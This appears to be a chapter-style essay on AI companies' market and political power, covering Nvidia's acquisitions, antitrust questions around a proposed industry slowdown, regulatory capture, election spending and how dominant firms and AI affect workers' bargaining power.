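Companies usually have to report a large acquisition to the US government, which can sue to block it. In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, without buying the company. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The reported price ranges from $17 billion to $20 billion. The companies did not file the deal for a competition review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

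Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, so formally nobody took control of it. But The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that Groq had been one of the most credible independent challengers in its kind of chip, and has since been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild around its remaining staff. Nvidia made a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people.

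The Justice Department began looking into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It had reached no conclusion when the news site PYMNTS covered the inquiry. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal, and a fine alone may do little to deter such deals. For example, if a company would gain $5 billion by removing a rival and faced a one in four chance of a $2 billion fine, its expected fine would be only $0.5 billion.

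Nvidia calls the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". Authorities elsewhere have been more willing to judge deals by their substance rather than their legal form. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, counted as a merger, but then cleared the merger.

None of this requires political influence, because a company can use a gap in the law without having lobbied for it. How officials respond once they know about the gap is better evidence of such influence. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal questioned the Groq deal in March 2026. If large firms keep making such deals for years and neither Congress nor the agencies respond, it will start to look as if officials are leaving the gap open to favour those firms.

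### Hugging Face and the ruling on Run:ai

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, outright for $12.93 billion. The price was about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor. The payments company Stripe had also just bought OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, for more than $7 billion, so developers were losing two independent routes to AI models within weeks.

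The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia could hurt rivals without banning anyone from the site. If the site first showed developers a version of each model tuned for Nvidia's chips, many would probably never look for the version that ran on AMD's.

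Nvidia also has a good reason to keep the site popular. It sells more chips when more people run open models, and some of its biggest customers, such as Google and Amazon, now design their own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to all models, frameworks, clouds and computing platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). The promise about computing platforms deserves the most attention, because it would require Nvidia to help developers use its competitors' chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

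In Europe the Hugging Face deal may be too small to review. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, explains that for a merger to be reviewed, at least two of the companies must normally each have more than €250 million of turnover in the European Union. Hugging Face has about $150 million worldwide. A revenue threshold suits a merger between two supermarket chains better than the purchase of a start-up, which can seriously threaten a large firm years before it earns much.

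The European Commission used to review small mergers by inviting national authorities to refer them, even when those authorities had no power to review the mergers themselves. The EU's highest court stopped that practice in September 2024. The Commission then turned to countries whose authorities can "call in" deals below the usual review thresholds, according to the law firm Weil. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing work among chips, and referred it to the Commission.

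The Commission found no competition problem and approved the purchase, but Nvidia sued in January 2025. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Nvidia v Commission* (2025), the company argues that such referrals are unlawful because the Italian power is loosely defined and discretionary, and that Italy made its request too late. At the hearing in March, Nvidia's lawyers told the judges that the Commission's approach affects all of the company's deals (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*), which explains why it would challenge a decision in its favour.

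The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If it accepts only the argument about timing, the Commission can keep taking such cases and ask for them sooner. If it rejects referrals based on call-in powers altogether, the Commission would lose its main way of reviewing deals like Run:ai, and perhaps the Hugging Face deal, which ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate. Either side could appeal the ruling.

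### Friendlier enforcers who still investigate

The US government has become more lenient toward technology mergers in general. In August 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on promoting competition (Axios, 2025). That November, the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) links the change to the industry's overtures to the administration and to a split among politicians who had been united in wanting to restrain big technology companies.

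Yet the same department has continued an investigation of Nvidia that began under Biden, covering its acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and whether it put pressure on chip buyers. France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its own investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A captured agency would be more likely to drop such a case, but it might also let the case run for years without a result, and outsiders would struggle for a long time to tell that from a genuine investigation. When journalists asked about Hugging Face, the department declined to comment but added, oddly for an antitrust enforcer investigating the industry, that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's name for AI.

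The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, the British company that licenses processor designs to Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Arm has started to compete in data-centre chips, so it could gain by giving these customers worse terms or withholding its newest designs. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020 but gave up in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued to stop the deal. This is about the clearest case of merger law stopping a dominant AI supplier from gaining more market power.

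### Asking for permission to slow down

Competition law also applies to agreements between AI companies. In the summer of 2026, many people at the leading labs decided that AI was advancing too fast to be safe. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of the labs' employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if it became necessary. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down and warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

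Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' difficulty as one in which nobody can afford to brake alone. The table gives invented yearly gains in billions of dollars, for Lab A and then Lab B, after subtracting the cost of accidents:

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Lab A races** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

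Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. Racing earns Lab A 8 instead of 6 if Lab B holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if Lab B races. Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 4. To earn 6 each, they need an agreement to hold back that they can both trust.

Labs considering an agreement to slow down face the same payoffs as two companies fixing prices. Each company would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they agree not to. So the labs' wish for an agreement is no evidence about whether it would be good for anyone else. Suppose six labs each spend $2 billion on a new model every six months and agree to do so once a year instead. If customers keep paying the same, the labs together save $12 billion a year, while customers wait longer for better models. The public gains only if the slower pace prevents enough harm to outweigh the delay.

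Under American law, a lab that pauses by itself raises little antitrust concern, but an agreement among labs to pause raises more (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would reduce the risk of prosecution but wouldn't stop private lawsuits, so cautious lawyers would prefer an exemption from Congress.

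#### Two readings of the request

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let labs talk about safety. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a "moat" is whatever keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they also propose a way to organise safety talks. A company that is ahead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

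There are good reasons to doubt that this was the whole motive. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also responded favourably, though a rule that only preserved Anthropic's lead would have hurt them. The idea also predated Amodei's essay, since senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration had its own reasons to dislike a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

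Even rivals who disagree about everything else can share an interest in keeping newcomers out. The terms of a waiver would therefore be a better guide to its effect on competition than its supporters' motives. A waiver would do little to shield incumbents from new competitors if it covered only test results and release dates, required an official to attend discussions, was open to any lab and expired after two years. A permanent waiver that let six companies decide how fast everyone could develop AI would shield them very effectively.

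Congress has granted both narrow and broad exemptions from antitrust law. A 2015 exemption only lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Congress gave insurance companies a much broader exemption in 1945, which health insurers kept until 2021.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, the subscribers treat the companies' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors. American courts usually require more evidence than this, because companies may act or speak alike simply because they have reached the same conclusion. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them.

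Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. His remark could mean that such work is already lawful, or it could help the subscribers argue that the companies went ahead without permission. The subscribers' suit may well fail, but it makes the labs' worry about private lawsuits more credible.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts were not a random sample, but a business lobby would have had little reason to pick people hostile to business. Because guidance would be easier to withdraw than a law, it would give the labs less protection and be safer for everyone else. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust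 Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The White House Accord

Instead of receiving a waiver, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. To carry out the accord, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law.

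This is still more than the industry expected from Trump. In June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described companies that had counted on a hands-off president and now faced a proposed system for vetting their models. Some of them missed the Biden approach. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the administration had publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, but fears of cyberattacks led it to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

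The leading labs have come to support outside testing. That is welcome if they mean it, but it is also the kind of rule large firms can easily afford, as Thierer and other critics of regulation have complained. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the *Washington Examiner*, makes the accusation directly, arguing that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

The Accord doesn't yet support the accusation of regulatory capture, because it binds only companies that can pay. It would look more like capture if the January standards described what the six signatories already do and Congress then required every start-up to do the same. The auditors are another weak point. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an agency that was too strict could lose the business. Letting an AI lab pick its own auditor could create the same problem.

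### State laws and the European Union

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, and large companies have spent years trying to stop or soften them. They have also disagreed with one another. The table includes defeats of single companies as well as of the industry:

| Date | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California bill on AI safety and liability, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | The governor vetoed it |
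| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, which several large companies supported and Amodei opposed | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| September 2025 | California law making large developers publish safety plans, which industry groups opposed and Anthropic supported | The governor signed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Trump signed it |
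| December 2025 | New York law on frontier models, which industry groups opposed | The governor signed it after softening it |
| June 2026 | Order restricting Anthropic's best models | Anthropic had to switch them off |
| September 2026 | Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | An appeals court upheld it |

The record is too mixed to show that AI companies write their own rules. The 99–1 vote is especially strong evidence against that claim, because the companies lost even though the president's party controlled both chambers. They did better where one official could decide, and most of their gains came from a governor's veto, a governor's edits and a president's order. This fits the idea that influence works best when a decision doesn't require a full vote, but seven decisions are too few to prove it, and single officials were also responsible for Anthropic's worst defeats. As Peinert would expect,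 a company that relies on a president's goodwill can lose it suddenly.

The California law shows how hard it is to recognise a captured rule. Its duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, some of Anthropic's best models of 2026 fell below that threshold. Lawmakers probably chose a sensible number that better training methods then made outdated, though a reader might suspect that a lobbyist chose it. The innocent explanation will be harder to believe if the threshold is still there several years from now.

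Europe has had a similar argument about when AI rules should take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI inside products like machinery. American technology companies had wanted looser rules, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the model developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. Because both the dominant firms and their would-be challengers wanted a delay, the proposal is weak evidence of regulatory capture, even if the dominant firms benefit.

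### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have recently put much more money into elections than into lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024. In 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. This fits Kim's complaint that lobbying reports leave out most political spending.

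In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. A divided industry is less able to capture politicians, because those who offend one company can turn to its rival for support. But the two sides' funding was unequal, and they may still agree on issues important to both, such as keeping taxes on AI low.

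Counting how many of their candidates won in the November midterms is a poor way to measure such groups' influence. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates, 34 of whom were certain to win, and 3 of the other 6 also win. Its record is 37 wins out of 40, but its candidates won only half of the races where money might have mattered. The group may also have gained a lot without changing any result, if other politicians saw what it spent and decided not to regulate AI. To detect that, researchers would have to compare how similar legislators voted on AI before and after the group spent money in their districts.

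### A count of capture in the news

A study from the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) searched news coverage for ways the AI industry might capture regulation and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. It covered more than lobbying and donations, so it could pick up the jobs for former officials that worry Zingales.

The count of 249 is much less informative than the list of mechanisms. It doesn't measure how common capture is, because the study did not count the times when companies tried the same things and failed, or when officials ignored them. Journalists are more likely to write about a lobbyist who gets a clause deleted than about one who fails, and one notorious episode can generate dozens of articles. But the most successful influence may never reach the news, so the true number could be higher.

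A company can also use one of these mechanisms without capturing the regulator. For example, a company that hires a former regulator may want her contacts or only her knowledge of the rules. To determine whether the 249 instances are evidence of capture, researchers could follow a random sample of rules where companies used each of the 27 mechanisms, and compare the final texts with those of similar rules where companies had not used it.

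### Public opinion as a check

An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. This public concern helps explain why so few senators were willing to defend a ban on state AI laws, and why a president who disliked regulation ended up announcing deadlines for auditors.

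But a majority doesn't automatically get what it wants. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on the price of petrol. The poll also doesn't show what people would give up for a slower pace, and many of them use AI every day. If a specific rule made their assistant worse or more expensive, some of the 64% might side with the company, as Gratton and Lee's theory predicts.

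Public opinion also works best as a check on decisions that voters hear about. Many people can form a view on whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, but very few will read the minimum standards due in January or learn how a court in Luxembourg interpreted a merger rule. If AI companies are capturing their regulators, the evidence is more likely to be in these obscure decisions.

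## What dominant firms do to workers' bargaining power

Few voters follow the technical decisions in which a company can get its way unnoticed, but unions employ staff to follow them. Unions can also fund campaigns and go on strike. A firm that weakened its workers' bargaining power would therefore face less opposition from unions, as well as saving on wages.

Workers can lose bargaining power because few other employers would hire them, because their own employer no longer needs them, or because the rules of bargaining change. A shortage of employers is a form of market power, but a firm can replace workers without having any market power. A small accountancy firm with dozens of competitors can also use AI in place of a clerk, so not every AI-related pay cut can be blamed on dominant firms.

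### When few employers are hiring

Suppose a firm has 100 workers on $30 an hour and must offer $30.10 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, the new worker costs $30.10 plus an extra 10 cents for each of the other 100, or $40.10 in total. The firm won't hire someone who adds only $40 an hour, even though it pays its present staff $10 less than that. In general, such a firm earns most when it pays

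wage = value added × e / (1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. Someone who adds $40 an hour earns $32 if e is 4 and about $27 if e is 2. If people could change jobs as easily as shoppers change brands, e would be enormous and the wage would approach $40.

Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* illustrates e with the question of how many workers would quit within a year if their employer cut pay by 5%. In a perfectly competitive market, nearly all would. If e is 4, the workforce shrinks by about 20%, and if e is 2, by about 10%.

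People also stay in a job for a short commute or a good boss, so even an employer with many competitors has some monopsony power. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt, 2021) examines what concentration adds, using American hospital mergers that reduced the number of employers. After the mergers that raised local concentration most, nurses and pharmacy workers earned about 6.8% less within four years than they otherwise would have. Skilled staff outside healthcare roles lost about 4%, while cafeteria and maintenance workers, who could easily work in other industries, had no measurable loss. Mergers between hospitals in different areas had no such effect, so the losses probably weren't caused by general cost-cutting after a merger. They were smaller where unions were strong.

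Technology companies have held down pay by agreement. In the late 2000s Apple, Google, Intel and several others secretly promised not to recruit one another's staff, until the Justice Department investigated. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Matthew Gibson, 2021) compared pay at these companies with pay elsewhere, before and after the investigation, and estimated that the agreements had cut salaries by 5.6%. Even well-paid engineers evidently had too few good alternatives to escape the effect. But the companies had to collude to lower pay, which suggests that none of them had enough power over wages to do it alone. This collusion is also a good reason to exclude hiring from any antitrust waiver that lets AI labs discuss safety.

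Top AI researchers now have very strong bargaining power. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. An employer with much power over wages would not need to offer that much.

People who label data or do other small online tasks are at the opposite extreme. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube et al., 2020) estimated that e was about 0.1 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where companies post such tasks. By the formula, these workers would get less than a tenth of the value they add. Many companies post tasks there, though, so pay can be this low without a dominant employer. Workers may find it hard to compare thousands of tiny jobs.

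### When the employer can do without them

Suppose a worker's job brings a firm 100, she could earn 40 elsewhere, and she and the firm split the gain from working together equally. If the firm would get nothing without her, the gain is 100 − 40 = 60, and she earns 40 + 60/2 = 70. If AI would let the firm get 40 without her, the gain shrinks to 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, and she earns 40 + 20/2 = 50. Her pay falls by 20, even though she keeps her job and does it as well as before.

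This can happen even if the firm has no market power and is one of hundreds in its city. If its competitors use the same AI, the pay she could get elsewhere may fall too. If that fell from 40 to 20, she would earn 20 + 20 = 40 at this firm. AI can also raise her pay by making her more productive. If she could still earn 40 elsewhere but added 150 with AI's help, she would earn 40 + 35 = 75.

A dominant AI supplier could even help the worker by charging a high price. If her employer had to pay 20 for the AI that would replace her, it would keep only 20 without her, so her wage would rise from 50 to 60.

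### When a monopolist sells the AI

People whom AI has already replaced have less reason to welcome expensive AI, as Athey and Scott Morton show in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), using a model of a country that imports its AI. In one part of the economy, firms choose whether to adopt AI that does all the work of their less skilled staff. If they adopt it, those workers move to the other part, where each additional worker adds less output than the last, so their wages fall.

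Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk needs half an hour to prepare a tax return. AI takes over tax returns, and the clerks become hairdressers. Ignoring firms' other costs and profits:

| | Hourly wage | Tax return | Haircut | Hours of work to buy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $20 | $10 | $10 | 1.00 |
| AI at a competitive price | $12 | $4 | $10 | 1.17 |
| AI from a monopolist | $12 | $6 | $10 | 1.33 |

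The monopolist charges $6 because at any higher price firms would go back to clerks, who would now prepare a return for $6, down from $12. Below that limit, a price rise doesn't bring back any clerks' jobs, but it makes tax returns more expensive for everyone. The former clerks lose when AI arrives and again when its seller, which employs none of them, raises the price. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

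If hairdressing absorbed the clerks better and their wage fell only to $16, they would need 0.88 hours to buy both at the competitive price, so AI would leave them better off than before. But a monopolist could then charge $8, and they would need 1.13 hours. Athey and Scott Morton therefore want governments to keep AI prices close to cost and to help other industries, such as teaching and nursing, make good use of displaced workers.

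The monopolist can also charge each firm a fixed access fee on top of the fee for use. That leaves room for fewer firms, so customers have less to choose from. The model gives the overall effect on a country's living standards as

living standards with AI / without AI = (old unit cost / new unit cost)^a × (F / (F + access fee))^(a / (σ − 1)) × (new income / old income)

Suppose the industries using AI account for half of spending (a = 1/2), and σ, which measures how readily customers switch between products, is 3. If AI cuts unit costs by 15%, that alone raises living standards by about 8%. An access fee equal to a quarter of a firm's other fixed cost, F, lowers them by about 5%. If payments to the foreign supplier and lower wages also reduce national income by 10%, people are about 8% worse off than without AI. Capping only one fee may not help, because the monopolist would raise the other,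 as Athey and Scott Morton find.

This result depends on several assumptions. If the remaining jobs need skilled and less skilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, higher AI prices can partly protect the displaced workers. The model also assumes that profits go abroad, which fits most countries better than the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton note that domestic profits can have a similar effect if few people share in them. Finally, it assumes a single AI supplier, whereas several developers now compete at the frontier and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. The model is therefore more useful as a warning about what could happen if that competition ended.

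Lehr and Restrepo (2025) consider a situation closer to that of the worker who still has her job. They calculate that an AI company that cared mainly about labour market stability should at first charge even more than its profit-maximising price, especially if its AI might displace people on low incomes. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, which sells AI, but the argument is sound in principle. In the example, a price above $6 would bring clerks back, and a profit-seeking monopolist would keep its price just low enough to prevent that.

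### Proposition 22

Companies can also change the rules under which people work. A California law that took effect in 2020 would have classified many drivers for services such as Uber as employees, with rights to a minimum wage and sick leave. The companies said drivers wanted flexibility, and many did. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept app-based drivers as independent contractors but promised them some minimum earnings and help with health insurance. Their opponents spent about a tenth as much. Uber could also appeal directly to its riders, whom it had already mobilized in political fights elsewhere. In November 2020, about 59% of voters approved the measure.

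The measure required seven eighths of each chamber of the legislature to approve most amendments. Gratton and Lee recommend rules that are hard to repeal as a defence against powerful companies, but here companies used one to protect themselves. An appeals court weakened that protection in 2023 by striking out limits on the legislature's power over collective bargaining, and the state's highest court upheld the rest of the measure in 2024. In October 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft accepted this as part of a deal that also lowered their insurance costs.

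Proposition 22 shows that companies can rewrite labour rules, but monopoly profits didn't pay for the campaign. Uber lost nearly $7 billion in 2020, so its campaign money in effect came from investors. The companies also had to persuade a majority of voters.

### The challenge to the labour board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) runs union elections and rules on complaints about unfair treatment at most private employers in the United States. SpaceX and Amazon have both argued that the board is unconstitutional.

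In 2022 SpaceX fired eight engineers who had helped write and circulate an open letter criticising Elon Musk. When the National Labor Relations Board brought a case in January 2024, SpaceX sued. According to Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*, the company objected that the president could not freely remove the board's members and judges, and that the board acted as investigator, rule-maker and judge. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld orders freezing the board's case.

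SpaceX then got out of the NLRB's jurisdiction another way. It had long argued that it belonged under the law for railways and airlines, which the National Mediation Board (NMB) administers. The NLRB's top lawyer rejected this, but President Trump fired her in January 2025, and SpaceX asked again. Her acting successor sought the NMB's opinion. The NMB agreed with SpaceX in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), partly on the grounds that "space transport includes air travel".

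The NLRB dropped the engineers' case in February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026) explains that the railway and airline law has no equivalent protection for workers who act together without a union. Mealey's' *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026) reports that the court dismissed SpaceX's appeal in June, so the company never needed a final ruling on the constitutional question. Musk had spent heavily on the 2024 election. As with Robert Rubin's move to Citigroup, the sequence looks bad but doesn't prove a deal. SpaceX now owns xAI, so the question of which labour law applies could also arise for people who build AI models.

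Amazon has been less successful at avoiding the labour board, but it has gained a lot of time. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. NLRB* (2025) to order a halt to a board case about Amazon's delivery drivers, because a 1932 law bars federal courts from issuing such orders in labour disputes. In its *Application for Extension of Time* (2026), Amazon asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal. In June, a labour board judge ordered Amazon to bargain with the Teamsters union at a San Francisco delivery centre. Law360's *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility* notes that the ruling may let the board's Republican majority reconsider when it can order employers to bargain.

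Amazon's longest fight is over a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, where workers voted for a union in April 2022. The National Labor Relations Board ordered Amazon to bargain in April 2026. Amazon took the order to the Fifth Circuit, which declined to move the case to New York's appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon's Challenge to NYC Union Victory Stays in Fifth Circuit* (2026). *NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain with Staten Island workers* (Kingston, 2026) reports that both sides filed arguments in October and that talks had still not begun. Amazon points out that an employer can't appeal a union election directly and has to refuse to bargain first.

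The law makes it profitable for employers to delay a contract. If a contract would raise pay by $2 an hour for 5,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, each year of delay saves the employer $20 million, enough to cover large legal bills.

#### What the Supreme Court changed

The companies' main constitutional argument has now largely succeeded in a case they did not bring. On 29 June 2026, in a case about Trump's firing of an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of agencies like the FTC (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). HR Dive quoted a lawyer who expected the ruling to affect the labour board, though its full reach was unclear. In October the Court declined to hear an appeal from Gwynne Wilcox, a board member Trump had fired, according to Law360's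 *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. That left in place a ruling allowing her removal.

A president can now change the board's direction much faster, though the board and workers' right to organise remain. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, and in September the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time. The old rule had given workers some leeway to lose their temper on a picket line, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A later president could appoint members who favour unions just as quickly.

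In *An “Independent” Agency Faces its Limits* (Spencer, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that the board's rules keep changing with its political composition. The removal power that employers asked for will probably make this worse. It also makes influence over the White House more valuable to any large employer, which could strengthen the link between money and politics.

Like dominant firms, a nursing home, a pipeline company and the grocery chain Trader Joe's have made constitutional arguments against the labour board. Fry, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, found that Amazon went further than the others by also invoking a doctrine that limits agencies' power to decide major questions without clear permission from Congress. A rich company may be able to afford more inventive lawyers, but employers of all kinds commonly want to escape the board.

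### From the workplace to the ballot box

Workers who lose their unions may also lose political influence. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) studied American "right-to-work" laws, which let people in unionised workplaces avoid paying union fees, by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. After these laws passed, turnout was 2 to 3 percentage points lower and the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points. This is good evidence that weaker unions change elections, although a loss for one party isn't necessarily a gain for dominant firms.

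Unions can also limit monopsony power directly. *Union and Firm Labor Market Power* (Azkarate-Askasua and Zerecero, 2025) estimates from French manufacturing data that without unions, output would be 0.67% lower and social welfare 2.76% lower. Those figures come from a model of how wages and jobs would adjust, and French unions are very different from American ones.

An employer may also influence how its workers vote. *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies* (Avenancio-León, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways. Workers may decide for themselves that a policy that hurts their employer would hurt them too, or the employer may deliberately shape what they expect.

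Suppose a new tax-funded service would be worth $1,000 to a worker, but her employer warns that the tax might force it to close. In a one-company town, losing her job would cost her $15,000. If she believes the chance of closure is 10%, her expected loss is $1,500 and she votes against the service. In a city with many employers, losing her job might cost only $3,000, so her expected loss is $300 and she votes in favour. If the true chance is 1%, the warning has misled her into voting against her own interest in the town, but it doesn't change her vote in the city. This resembles political hold-up, with workers in place of customers, except that the employer only has to change what workers believe. It could also help explain why companies spend so little on campaigns.

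In a survey, Avenancio-León and colleagues found that people who worked for major local employers were more likely to hear political messages from their employer and to say that their employer influenced their vote. They then used national changes in each industry to predict where employers would become more dominant. For example, if meatpacking becomes more concentrated across the country, a county with many meatpacking jobs will probably be more affected than one with few, whatever its local politics. They found that greater employer dominance raised Republican turnout, and estimated that reducing it could have narrowly changed the results of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections.

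The method is much better than comparing company towns with cities. But an industry that is consolidating may also be closing plants or losing sales to imports, which could change votes without any pressure from employers. The claim about the two elections is also less dramatic than it sounds, since fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election.

Other research suggests that such pressure exists but is far from universal. Hertel-Fernandez's *Turning Americans into Employee Voters* reports a 2015 national survey in which 13% of workers had heard from their employer about political issues or candidates. Another 11% had received messages only about registering and voting.

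Workers don't always side with a dominant employer, either. Scheve, Serlin and White (2026), in *Market Power and Distorted Democracy in the Progressive Era*, studied the American steel industry from 1880 to 1916. Where the industry became more concentrated, voter turnout fell and support for left-wing parties rose, but legislators' positions on labour and antitrust policy diverged from voters' views. The steel companies seem to have gained influence over politicians while losing public support.

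Among the leading AI companies, this research applies best to Amazon, which employs about 1.5 million people, many of them in warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic have only a few thousand employees each, mostly in cities with many other jobs, so any power they hold over voters will come from people using their products.

### Workers who bargain over AI

Some unions have won limits on AI from powerful companies. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months against studios that included Amazon and Apple. Their contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, or from using AI-written material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job.

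These contracts are strong evidence that organised workers can sometimes succeed despite market power elsewhere. But the screenwriters had an established union and skills that the studios could not quickly replace. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. A strike also becomes a weaker threat as AI improves. In the bargaining example, a firm that can keep 40 without its worker loses less from a strike than a firm that would get nothing.

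*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes bargaining over data as well as labour. Writers, researchers and ordinary users would let trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies over how the companies use their information, what they report and what they pay. A contributor negotiating alone has almost no bargaining power, because information is easy to copy and the company can usually get something similar elsewhere.

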